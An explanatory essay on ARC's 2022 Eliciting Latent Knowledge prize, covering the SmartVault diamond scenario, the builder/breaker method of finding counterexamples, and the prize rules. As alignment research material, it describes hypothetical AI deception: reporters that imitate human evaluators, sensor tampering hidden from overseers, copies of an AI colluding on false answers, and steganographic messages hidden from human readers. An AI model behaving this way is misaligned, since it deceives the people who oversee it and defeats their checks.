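# Judging alignment proposals by counterexample in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

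## What problem did the prize set, and why could no answer key settle it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize, an AI safety research contest, in January and February 2022. It offered money for ideas on how to train an AI system to answer plain questions according to what it knows, even where the people asking cannot check. "Latent" means hidden from the questioner. Nobody had a list of correct solutions to mark the entries against. Instead, for each entry, ARC's researchers tried to describe a possible situation in which the proposed training would produce a system that gives clearly wrong answers despite knowing better. They called such a situation a counterexample.

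*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC in April 2021 as a non-profit for research on "intent alignment", roughly the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, a recruitment notice from early 2022, lists only two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. They aimed to find training strategies that would keep working however large models became and whatever went on inside them.

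The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a long report that Christiano and Xu wrote with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report explains the problem through a story about a diamond.

### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators that can detect and stop even sophisticated thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

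The core of this AI is the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. People judge the forecasts good or bad, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search then runs through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast that model scores highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, and for those the owner can judge only the forecast footage.

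Suppose that under one of the sequences a robber gets in, covers the lens with a screen showing the diamond, and leaves with the real one. The forecast footage looks perfect, so the search is likely to choose that sequence. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a photograph taped over the lens, and adds that the robber need not have outwitted the AI. A system that could stop any thief would still get a perfect score for letting this one through, because the score depends on the camera image.

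Christiano and Xu's group accept that more cameras would help for a while, but they do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat all the sensors at once. They also dislike the idea that an owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Christiano and colleagues propose instead to use information that the predictor already has. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, which it could hardly have done unless something in its computation kept track of the screen. This is what they mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Anybody can understand the sentence "the diamond is no longer in the room". An owner who could get that sentence out of the predictor could reject the plan without understanding how the robbery worked.

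### Two reporters with the same score

To get the sentence out, the owner adds a component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault. Because people can follow everything this AI does, they can write down answers they are sure of. Training then adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the written ones and is zero when they match perfectly.

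At least two very different reporters could come out of this. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor knows. The human simulator works out what a person would believe on seeing the same footage and actions, and answers that. Here are two worlds that look identical on camera:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The vault locks its door and the diamond stays | A robber takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the lens |
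| Can people follow the actions? | Yes | No |
| What the camera shows | The diamond on its pedestal | The diamond on its pedestal |
| What a person concludes | The diamond is there | The diamond is there |
| Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Yes | No |
| Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Yes | Yes |
| Can people label it correctly for training? | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only in World B, which cannot go into the training set with a correct label because the people writing the labels do not know they are in it. Obvious thefts can go in, but they do not help tell the reporters apart, because both give the answer that the diamond is gone.

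Let D be the set of labelled examples, h(x) the human answer on example x, and r(x) the reporter's answer. The loss L(r) is the number of examples in D on which r(x) and h(x) differ. If every label in D is correct, and people could see what happened in every example, the direct translator and the human simulator both match h(x) throughout, so they tie with a loss of zero. If k examples like World B are wrongly labelled "yes", the direct translator's loss rises to k while the human simulator's stays at zero, so the loss favours the wrong reporter.

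Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved versions of both halves of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, then under the paper's assumptions every fully capable system ends up imitating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce the imitator. The second theorem rules out a guarantee that such training will produce the honest reporter, but it does not show that training will ever fail to do so.

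The worry persisted after the contest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which presents a method of varying oversight quality during training, still explains the danger in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that developers have "only very crude tools" to control how models generalise beyond their training.

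If the loss cannot separate the two reporters, the usual way to try is with a regulariser, a term added to the training objective to make one kind of model more likely to emerge than another. Training then minimises L(r) + P(r), where P(r) is a penalty on, say, the reporter's size or the amount of computation it does. When L(r) is zero for both reporters, only the penalty distinguishes them. Ordinary regularisers probably rule out silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it always replies "banana". The human simulator, however, follows one coherent rule, and in a sense the right one, since people did produce the labels by looking at the footage and the actions. A useful penalty has to fall harder on the human simulator than on the direct translator, and why that is difficult depends on how each might work inside.

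### When the predictor's concepts are not ours

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. For example, "a screen covers the lens" and "the diamond is on its pedestal" might both have arrows to "the camera shows a diamond". Someone who sees the footage knows the value of that last variable and can work back to the likely values of the others. This is called inference, and it can take a lot of computation in a large net. They don't expect a real neural network to be this tidy, but a good training strategy ought to be able to handle this simple case.

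In the simplest version, the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports which of the human net's values matches its location. The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor's net, then does inference in the human net, where the diamond looks safe.

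An ontology mismatch is a gap between the concepts a predictor uses and those humans use. Some mismatches are easy to bridge, such as translating coordinates into rooms, but others can be much wider. The predictor might represent the world as atoms or fields where people think of solid objects, or forecast events from regularities in society that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues find these neat examples useful but do not think them likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal structures match nothing a human would recognise as a concept.

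A mismatch between the predictor's net and the human's affects the direct translator more than the human simulator. As the predictor's net grows larger and stranger, the translator may need a longer dictionary. The simulator stays about the same size because it needs only the human net and a way to find the footage and actions. A penalty that favours the translator when the predictor is simple can therefore favour the simulator as the predictor becomes more complex. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, accordingly identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

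The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected that people could learn the predictor's concepts, given enough time and AI assistance. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* focuses on cases where the computing budget runs out before they finish. Christiano and colleagues also wanted any solution to cost about as much to train and run as the system it replaces, and to do the original job about as well, because developers would otherwise have a commercial reason not to use it.

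### Why nobody held the answers

It was unclear whether ELK had a solution. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists that works in every case. By the time of the contest, ARC could describe a case in which each strategy its researchers had thought of would fail.

Experiments could not replace the missing answer key. The entries were methods for training systems more capable than any that existed in 2022, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the models of the day were too weak for good tests of such problems. Much stronger models exist now, but scoring a reporter also requires someone who knows the true answer. In the case that matters, the predictor has learned something that no person knows, so nobody can score the reporter.

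The missing answer often turns up later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The Alignment Research Center's hard case rules out later confirmation too. The tampering may have disconnected the camera and the actuators from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation, so that no further action the owner takes will reveal that anything is wrong.

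Researchers have since built test versions of the problem with known answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) examines whether one can read the truthful answer from a model's internal activity while the model, in an untruthful persona, gives a different one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. They scored each method by whether it helped an auditor guess the secret. This work is evidence about which methods extract hidden information from language models. But in the second paper, the researchers could score the results because they had planted the secret themselves, in human terms. Success at recovering such a secret doesn't show that a method would work on a predictor whose concepts no human shares.

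Mathematical proof could not settle whether a proposal worked either. A proof requires no experiments, but the statement to be proved must be precise, and ELK had no such statement. Christiano and colleagues offered informal signs that a model knows something (for example, that its good forecasts depend on a part of its computation that tracks the fact), but did not define knowledge. They did not expect a definition before somebody solved the problem, and wrote that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

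One of their examples shows why a definition is hard to give. Suppose that people believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and the AI's model contains viruses instead. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and somebody asks the AI whether there was miasma. If the cause was flu, Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes", because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner targeted the people on the guest list, the answer should be "no". The boundary between these cases is vague, and they regard drawing it as a job for philosophy rather than machine learning.

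In 2026, four years after the contest, Friedl and colleagues formally defined an honest answer as one that is at least as probable as any other, according to the system's own model of the world and given what it has observed. They assume that the system and its developers share the same set of variables, so the definition does not cover ontology mismatch, the case that ARC cared about most. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable with no counterpart in the system's model.

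Failures were easier to recognise than success. If the diamond is gone, the forecast depends on its absence, and the reporter still answers that it is in the room, it is clear without a theory of knowledge that the training went wrong. Every strategy ARC had considered by then failed in a similarly obvious way. Its researchers could work out these failures on paper, in a game where a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it.

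## How does the builder and breaker method test an idea?

Christiano used the method before its two players were called the builder and the breaker. *My research methodology*, his 2021 essay, describes alternating between thinking of a training algorithm that might produce a well-behaved AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an "egregiously misaligned" one, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. A story in which the algorithm costs too much to compete with ordinary training also counts against it. Once Christiano has either kind of story, he rejects the algorithm and looks for one that can handle the story.

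For ELK, Christiano and colleagues turned this into a game. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which describes how the predictor and the people might think. For example, both might reason with Bayes nets, but different ones.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case. Here it is the direct translator.
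4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. Here it is the human simulator.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and look for a contradiction in the story, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy. One person can play both parts, as Christiano does in the essay.

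Builders do sometimes win at step five. The essay considers imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In Christiano's failure story, the AI models the world atom by atom and reads its camera data off a simulated computer, so it never needs to learn how atoms relate to anything people care about. This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the story was easy to repair, because the same problem arises if the AI's model is just lower-level than ours, or alien. Christiano went back to looking for a better algorithm.

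Both players can leave out details. A strategy usually starts as a rough idea that could describe many different algorithms, and the breaker tries to defeat them all with one counterexample. If that proves hard, the builder adds details, which give the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this informality to that of a mathematician who leaves steps out of a proof because they could be written out. If the breaker cannot make a vague counterexample precise when asked, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too soon.

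### Why the worst case, and why on paper?

Under the worst-case standard, a single failure rules out a strategy, however unlikely the situation in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues want this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon after AI passes that level. For instance, a method that relies on people seeing through the AI's tricks could fail quickly once the AI becomes better at tricks than people are at spotting them. There might be little warning and little time to invent a replacement, so they want a strategy that will keep working as models grow.

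This is a harder target, but Christiano argues that it may be easier to work towards. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less effort than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also focus on very simple imaginary cases, because a strategy meant to work everywhere must work in those too. And they do not need to forecast what future AI will look like. Christiano and colleagues add that they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

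Experiments are still necessary. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought it about as likely as not that there would be no big theoretical insight, in which case only empirical work would matter. The essay therefore recommends doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time. Theory also cannot answer some questions. An argument might show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than an unaligned one, without showing whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and that difference matters a great deal.

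One objection is that real neural networks don't do tidy inference in a Bayes net, as the imaginary models do. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do something similar in places, and that no known alignment scheme relies on a model being messy. A scheme that fails on a simple model is therefore unlikely to succeed on a complicated one. This is reasonable, but it rests on the schemes known by 2021, and somebody could still invent one that relies on messiness.

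### One exchange, move by move

In one exchange from the ELK report, the labels contain no errors, so the builder has to separate the two reporters with a penalty.

The builder begins by penalising complexity in the reporter. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including the relationships between its concepts, and a procedure for doing inference in it. A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. The builder can increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then has to locate only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the entire human model.

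The breaker replies by describing a world where the predictor is so large that the translator is more complex than the simulator. This is possible because the simulator's complexity is fixed, while the translator's can keep rising with the size of the predictor's net. The penalty favours the translator only while it is less complex than the simulator, so it no longer does so in this world.

Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, and gets progressively longer if it uses molecules, atoms, or fields instead. The builder can't avoid this problem by asking only one question, because even one concept can be arbitrarily hard to locate. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a finite number of layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same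 effect.

So the builder penalises computation time instead, because the simulator has to do inference across the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator might just look the answer up. The breaker can reply, as before, that in a net with ten trillion nodes the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer anything.

This time the reply is not quite enough, because the simulator may need more computation too. By this stage of the game, the simulator is doing the best inference it can, which can take an enormous amount of computation. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor may provide more to reuse, so a larger n might help the builder.

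The breaker therefore also specifies that, in this world, the training questions do not require hard inference. The simulator can then get a perfect score with a fixed amount of computation, h. The translator's computation still grows with n, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator again.

The builder can question whether that world is possible, since exact inference sometimes takes too much computation. For example, nobody can quickly work out the contents of an encrypted message without the key. But the predictor may not be able to decrypt the message either, in which case the translator has no answer to report, and the question favors neither reporter. The builder needs training questions that take a lot of computation for the simulator and little for the translator, and also has to show that the simulator could not save computation in some other way.

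The breaker wins this round only narrowly, because Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that would make the proposal work. They thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones. The Alignment Research Center left this possibility open in its contest announcement. Entrants had to assume that a human questioner could not think of questions requiring hard inference, but they were welcome to find a way to generate some.

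### What makes a counterexample valid?

According to Christiano and colleagues, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. To make the model's answer unambiguously wrong, a breaker should usually ask about something concrete that people can easily grasp, and should choose a clear case. If a thief shaves a sliver off the diamond, people could argue about whether "the diamond" is still there, so a breaker should choose a different theft. It is easiest to argue that the model knows an event happened when it correctly predicts the event's visible effects while denying that the event happened.

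Suppose the SmartVault swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it has modelled the swap. It can also predict what people would say about whether a diamond is "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, the breaker has a valid counterexample. If the predictor has not modelled the swap either, the case is not a valid counterexample, because even a perfect translator would give the same wrong answer.

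Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing the real world with one where the reporter's answer would have been right. Suppose the fake diamond's glint differs from the real one's by too little for a person to notice, and the predictor forecasts the fake's glint. That forecast would have been less accurate if the real diamond had stayed in place. This is evidence that the forecast depends on the swap, and so that the predictor in some sense knows about it.

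The test case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible. It does not have to be likely, so a builder cannot dismiss it as far-fetched. In Christiano's essay, a "plausible" failure story is roughly one that does not contradict anything known about the world.

A breaker's counterexamples are easy to misread as predictions. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was for. Demski argues only that rewards cannot rule this out, but someone who reads the alignment literature might conclude that researchers confidently expect it. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

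### Who has to convince whom?

The builder bears most of the burden of proof. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was good enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is basically plausible until someone shows that it isn't, "so I have a pretty low bar".

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, one participant proposed training the reporter against a series of evaluators, from H1, who is easy to fool, to H100, who has full human ability. Whenever the reporter deceived an evaluator, it would receive a severe penalty and then face a slightly stronger evaluator. The participant hoped it would learn never to deceive anybody. Someone replied that the reporter might instead predict that the series would end with H100 and answer as H100 would. It would then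 get a perfect score in training and still hide anything that H100 could not detect.

The participant next proposed showing the reporter only H1's labels, with perhaps one in ten deliberately wrong. The reporter would earn 1 point for agreeing with a correct label and 10 for correcting a wrong one, and lose 1,000 for any other answer. H100's labels would determine the score, but the reporter would never see them, which was meant to keep it from learning to imitate H100.

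The reply asked the participant to imagine drawing programs at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first one with a perfect score. A program that imitates H100 would pass. The reply acknowledged that real training is not a random draw, but said "it's on the builder to provide a compelling argument" that training will not find this kind of program. The fact that the reporter never sees H100's labels does not help the builder's case, because the reporter is never shown how to translate the predictor's concepts either, and the builder is counting on it to learn that.

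The breaker uses a very general strategy here, which the contest announcement describes as "get what you train for". If the builder trains a model to minimise a loss L, the breaker describes a model that chooses its answers precisely to minimise L. When the labels come from people, this model predicts what people will write. When the loss also penalises inconsistent answers, the model works out which answers will look consistent. Demski explains that this works because feedback that fits the intended lesson also fits an accurate model of the process that produces the feedback.

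If the breaker supposes that training produces a model that deliberately tries to minimise its loss L, the breaker must still describe a case in which minimising L does not lead the model to answer honestly. The builder can then argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model, perhaps because a regulariser penalises it, or that the strategy works even with that model.

### How does this differ from a proof?

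A strategy succeeds if it produces an honest reporter in every situation the breaker may describe, so one failure shows that it does not succeed. Checking situations one by one cannot show that it succeeds, because nobody can list them all. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, provided they satisfy its assumptions, but the builder and breaker method produces only a collection of failures and the strategies they rule out.

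The best outcome Christiano hoped for was a convincing argument for safety, together with years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story. He did not expect a literal proof. How strongly those attempts support a proposal depends partly on who made them and how hard they tried.

Computer scientists also study worst cases, but theirs are more exact. If an algorithm runs slowly on a certain graph, they can list every point and connection in that graph, whereas no story about the world can include every detail. Christiano accepts that this gives traditional theorists a better grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he sees a precedent for using stories in early cryptography. Researchers began with stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper learns nothing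 useful about a message from seeing its encrypted form. So informal stories can lead to theorems, though Christiano concedes that most of theoretical computer science leaves this stage quickly.

Demski also sees the game as a route towards formal argument, and prefers to think of it as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and they divide up the possible mistakes. Most naturally, the breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and the builder against rejecting one that would work. Alex Turner objected that the method can lead researchers to abandon promising ideas too early.

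According to Demski, a good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. Early in the game, both plans and objections are informal. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that suggests the plan is plausible enough to be worth stating more carefully. The builder then spells out the assumptions and the steps of the argument, and the breaker looks for an implausible assumption or a gap between steps.

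Demski notes that the game does not have to use the worst case. A builder could argue that a plan will probably work, and answer a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it improbable. ARC's contest did not allow that answer.

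## What did an entry have to do to win money?

To win $5,000, an entry had to propose a training strategy that handled every counterexample the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published. The entry still won if ARC's researchers then broke the strategy with a new counterexample.

An entry could win money by getting past every known objection, even if someone then found a new counterexample to it. In its own research, ARC was looking for a strategy that nobody could break, but it did not require one from entrants. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, told potential entrants that they only had to make one plausible move in the game, and that it was fine if the move failed like the ones before it. Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, described the contest as mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. That helps to explain the low bar, since someone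 who can answer every known objection probably understands the problem, even if their idea fails.

ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. For the minimum prize, it was enough that breaking the proposal required some new detail in the test case. ARC gave no criterion for distinguishing a new detail from a new idea. It paid nobody $50,000, and its contest results list prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* shows that the largest first-round prize went to Sam Marks.

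The intermediate prizes were for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, and for proposals that clarified the problem or were interesting in some other way. Entrants could also win one by showing how their own proposal fails, if the counterexample was new to ARC. For example, they could describe a very broad approach to ELK and then a situation in which every version of it fails. Entrants who offered no counterexample had to describe their strategy more precisely, so that ARC could tell how to implement it.

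### The rule in symbols

Let W be the set of all situations the breaker may describe, and let L be the part of W that ARC had already published. For a training strategy s, let F(s) be the set of situations in W where s fails. Then:

- s solves ELK if F(s) is empty.
- s earns the minimum prize if F(s) and L have no situation in common.

Since L is part of W, every solution would win the minimum prize, but a winner need not be a solution. Suppose W contained only five situations, w1 to w5, and ARC had published the first three:

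| Entry | Where it fails | Wins at least $5,000? | Solves ELK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | w2 | No | No |
| B | w4 and w5 | Yes | No |
| C | Nowhere | Yes | Yes |

An entry won money if ARC had not already published any of the situations in which it failed. The number and likelihood of those situations did not matter. Entry B could therefore win and entry A not, even if A failed in fewer situations, because ARC had already published one of A's failures and none of B's.

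The real W is infinite. ARC published nine features that a situation might have, rather than complete situations, so L contains whatever the breaker can build from those features. An entry had to work even in a situation with all nine at once.

One participant asked whether a counterexample would count if it was exponentially unlikely, and the Alignment Research Center accepted strategies that fail at random in training, as long as the probability of failure is small in every possible world. A strategy that fails in one training run in a billion, whatever the world is like, would therefore pass, but one that always fails in a particular world would not, even if that world had only a one in a billion chance of being ours.

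### The nine features of the hard case

All nine features describe the predictor, the human, or the relationship between them. As before, both reason with Bayes nets, and the human has limited help from AI assistants.

Size and complexity:

1. The translation between the two nets can be as complicated as the breaker likes.
2. The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes.
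3. The predictor's net is very large, but it has a short description that is simpler than the human's net.

Speed:

4. Each human concept depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's net, so translation takes more computation as that net grows.
5. The human simulator can answer the questions as well as the direct translator with much less computation.
6. A model can sometimes work out what people will believe before it knows what is true.

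Undetectable tampering:

7. Some actions lead to tampering that the predictor foresees, although nothing looks suspicious to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal it.
9. The actions that lead to hidden tampering may have nothing recognisably in common with actions that lead to visible tampering.

The breaker used features 1, 2, 4 and 5 to defeat the penalties on complexity and computation time. Feature 3 defeats a different regulariser, which rewards a reporter for helping to compress the predictor. Suppose specifying the predictor takes 1,000 bits, and only eight possible predictors would give consistent answers when paired with a certain reporter. Given the reporter, picking out the right predictor takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, a saving of 997 bits. The builder hopes that an honest reporter depends on more of the predictor's reasoning, so fewer predictors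 are consistent with it and the saving is larger. But if the predictor has a short description, a human simulator can memorise that description, save just as much, and still be simpler than the translator.

Features 2 and 3 are compatible if feature 2 is about the predictor's net written out in full and feature 3 is about the rules that generate it. Otherwise they seem to contradict each other, since each net is supposed to be simpler than the other. ARC gives the example of simple physical laws that describe a simulation requiring an enormous amount of computation.

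Feature 6 defeats a penalty on reporters that use "downstream" variables such as the forecast footage. The human simulator needs the footage, whereas the translator can use the events that cause it. But suppose that in the training examples, whenever the diamond is in the room at time T, by T+1 either it is still there or something has happened that leaves people too confused to answer confidently. Since the training set contains only confident answers, a reporter can get a perfect score without looking at the footage by answering "yes" for T+1 whenever it finds the diamond at T. This shortcut gives the wrong answer if a thief takes the diamond between T and T+1 and leaves a convincing fake.

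The tampering features are meant to counter proposals for catching the AI with better evidence. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a builder who installs extra sensors, does not train the predictor to forecast them, and shows their readings to the people who write the labels. The breaker replies that the reporter could work out those readings too, and answer as someone would who had seen them all. Some tampering might also fool any sensor. ARC imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If somebody cracked a fake egg, the machines could make the right sound and produce a yolk.

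The builder might instead look for an experiment that would expose the tampering afterwards. But an AI asked to design such an experiment could propose one that does the tampering itself, which would make even an untouched room look suspicious. To allow for this, the builder could measure how many steps it takes to make the room look suspicious, and distrust rooms where it takes very few. In ARC's example, an AI can use 10N + 100 steps to tamper in a way that takes N steps to undo. With N = 10, the tampering takes 200 steps and only 10 more reveal it, so the test works. With N = 200, the tampering takes 2,100 steps and undoing it takes 200. Tampering from scratch can take as few as 100 steps, so the heavily tampered room now looks safer than an untouched one.

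The last proposal relies on hidden tampering being similar to visible tampering. An AI that can put a false image on the camera could presumably have put up an absurd one by changing a few actions, and people would notice that. As a counterexample, the breaker describes an AI that first commits to a code calculated from its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the code. Changing one action now stops the tampering, so there is no similar sequence in which the tampering is visible.

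ARC let entrants argue that some of the nine features were impossible or could not occur together, instead of accepting them all. One participant, who had received money for an earlier idea, made this argument about undetectable tampering. The participant argued that there are only so many kinds of sensor, and that people with AI help could cover all the useful ones. The participant could not think of a case in which tiny machines would escape every tiny sensor, and asked for a specific example. But the builder had the burden of proof, so failing to think of such a case was not enough.

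ARC deliberately chose not to count one family of counterexamples against entries. A participant pointed out that an AI being checked for consistency against copies of itself might leave hints for the copies, so that they could all agree on false answers. ARC accepted that, in the worst case, this kind of counterexample applied to every proposal in its report, but it wanted to make progress on other difficulties first. It would "definitely" pay $50,000 for an entry it could break only in this way, so even the top prize did not require a proposal to work in every case.

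### A list that grew

When ARC announced the contest, it also paid four people for ideas they had already proposed: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). It then updated the list with counterexamples to these ideas, so a later entrant who submitted Dalrymple's idea unchanged would have won nothing.

The list could also grow during the contest, but it could not shrink. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could describe the idea in the comments, credit its source and post a counterexample, which all later entries had to handle. If ARC had published w4 halfway through, entry B in the table would have won if submitted in the first week but not in the last.

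Early entrants therefore had an advantage, although later ones could learn from whatever ARC had published in the meantime. ARC judged the entries submitted before 14 January as a first round, but it limited the early entrants' advantage by withholding summaries of the proposals, and the counterexamples to them, until after the final deadline. Under the published rule, an unpublished counterexample could not disqualify anyone, but a late entrant might spend weeks on an idea that ARC already knew how to break. ARC later acknowledged "slightly inconsistent standards" between the two halves of the contest, but did not specify which half it had judged more strictly.

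The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also moved the deadline. It first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, and warned that it might stop earlier if it received too many. After one potential entrant worried about putting in the time and then finding the contest closed, ARC promised to accept entries until 10 February, and later extended this to 15 February.

ARC asked entrants to keep their proposals private until the deadline. One entrant had wanted to publish a blog post when submitting, because open discussion would advance the research sooner. Such discussion had already helped one winner of a retroactive prize, who estimated that the winning idea would have been about half as likely without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The winner suggested giving Viteri 25 per cent of the money, based on the Shapley value, which sets each person's share by averaging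 what they add over every order in which people could join. Viteri adds nothing when counted first and half the idea's chance when counted second, which averages to a quarter.

### Replies, multiple entries and discretion

ARC warned that the rules were not fully precise and that prizes were at its discretion. People who were unsure could email a rough outline, and if ARC had time, it would send one of five replies:

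- The idea qualifies.
- It might qualify if the entrant makes it clearer and deals with a particular problem.
- ARC cannot easily understand it.
- It is unlikely to be on track.
- It definitely does not qualify.

One participant posted two rough ideas that ARC had judged to be covered by existing counterexamples. The first was to reward the AI for using concepts that people can recognise in its internal workings. The reply was that the best predictor might be one that people cannot understand, so the reward could make the predictor worse and uncompetitive. The participant objected that every penalty on the reporter has a drawback too. ARC's side answered that training the reporter might take only a tenth as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would then add only another tenth of the predictor's, whereas interfering with the predictor could make its reasoning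 much less efficient.

ARC also doubted that better training data alone could solve ELK, and it set a higher standard for proposals that looked only at the reporter's behaviour than for those that examined its internal structure. Anyone proposing a regulariser was supposed to have in mind at least one concrete case with all the listed features, and to check that the regulariser preferred the direct translator in that case.

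Entrants could submit several proposals, but ARC guaranteed them only as much as their best single proposal would have earned, and warned that it might not pay much more. ARC would have awarded Karnofsky $15,000, but Karnofsky was ineligible as a board member.

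## When did a counterexample count as new?

To win the minimum prize, an entry had to force the breaker to specify "something new about the test case". ARC had to decide for each entry whether the counterexample was new or an old one in another form. This decision could make a difference of at least $4,000, since prizes started at $5,000 and the honourable mentions ARC gave to some entries that did not qualify for a prize were worth $1,000.

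The reasoning is easiest to follow in one series of proposals from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (March 2022), in which each proposal deals with the counterexample that defeated the previous one.

### From varied answers to hidden messages

When a hacked camera makes a theft look exactly like a safe diamond, the direct translator still answers differently in the two cases, while the human simulator gives the same answers in both. So a builder might reward the reporter for varying its answers, based on how hard they are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

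The breaker describes a reporter that varies its answers arbitrarily. It works out which worlds a person would think possible after seeing the footage, and how likely each one is, then picks one at random and describes that. As the seed, or starting number, for the random choice, it uses the predictor's internal state, treated as a string of meaningless digits. That state is different in the safe world and the hacked one, so the reporter may well describe them differently, but which description goes with which world is accidental.

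Entrants already had to handle worlds where human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. In those worlds, the randomised version is also simpler and faster than translation. The Alignment Research Center therefore treated the counterexample as already listed and gave the best proposals of this kind an honourable mention.

A direct translator's answers vary, and they also contain information in a form that is easy to use. The next proposal rewards the reporter when a second AI does well at a task using the reporter's answers. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's internal activations. Other entrants had it predict later observations, tamper with sensors, or defend them.

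This helps against the random seed if the second AI has limited computing power. In principle, a description of a randomly chosen world contains information about the seed used to choose it, but extracting that information could take far more computation than the second AI can do.

The breaker's next move is steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. If the reporter chooses among eight ways of saying that the diamond is in the room, each answer carries three hidden bits (2³ = 8), and a hundred answers carry 300. The second AI can learn the code, and a person reading the answers would see nothing odd.

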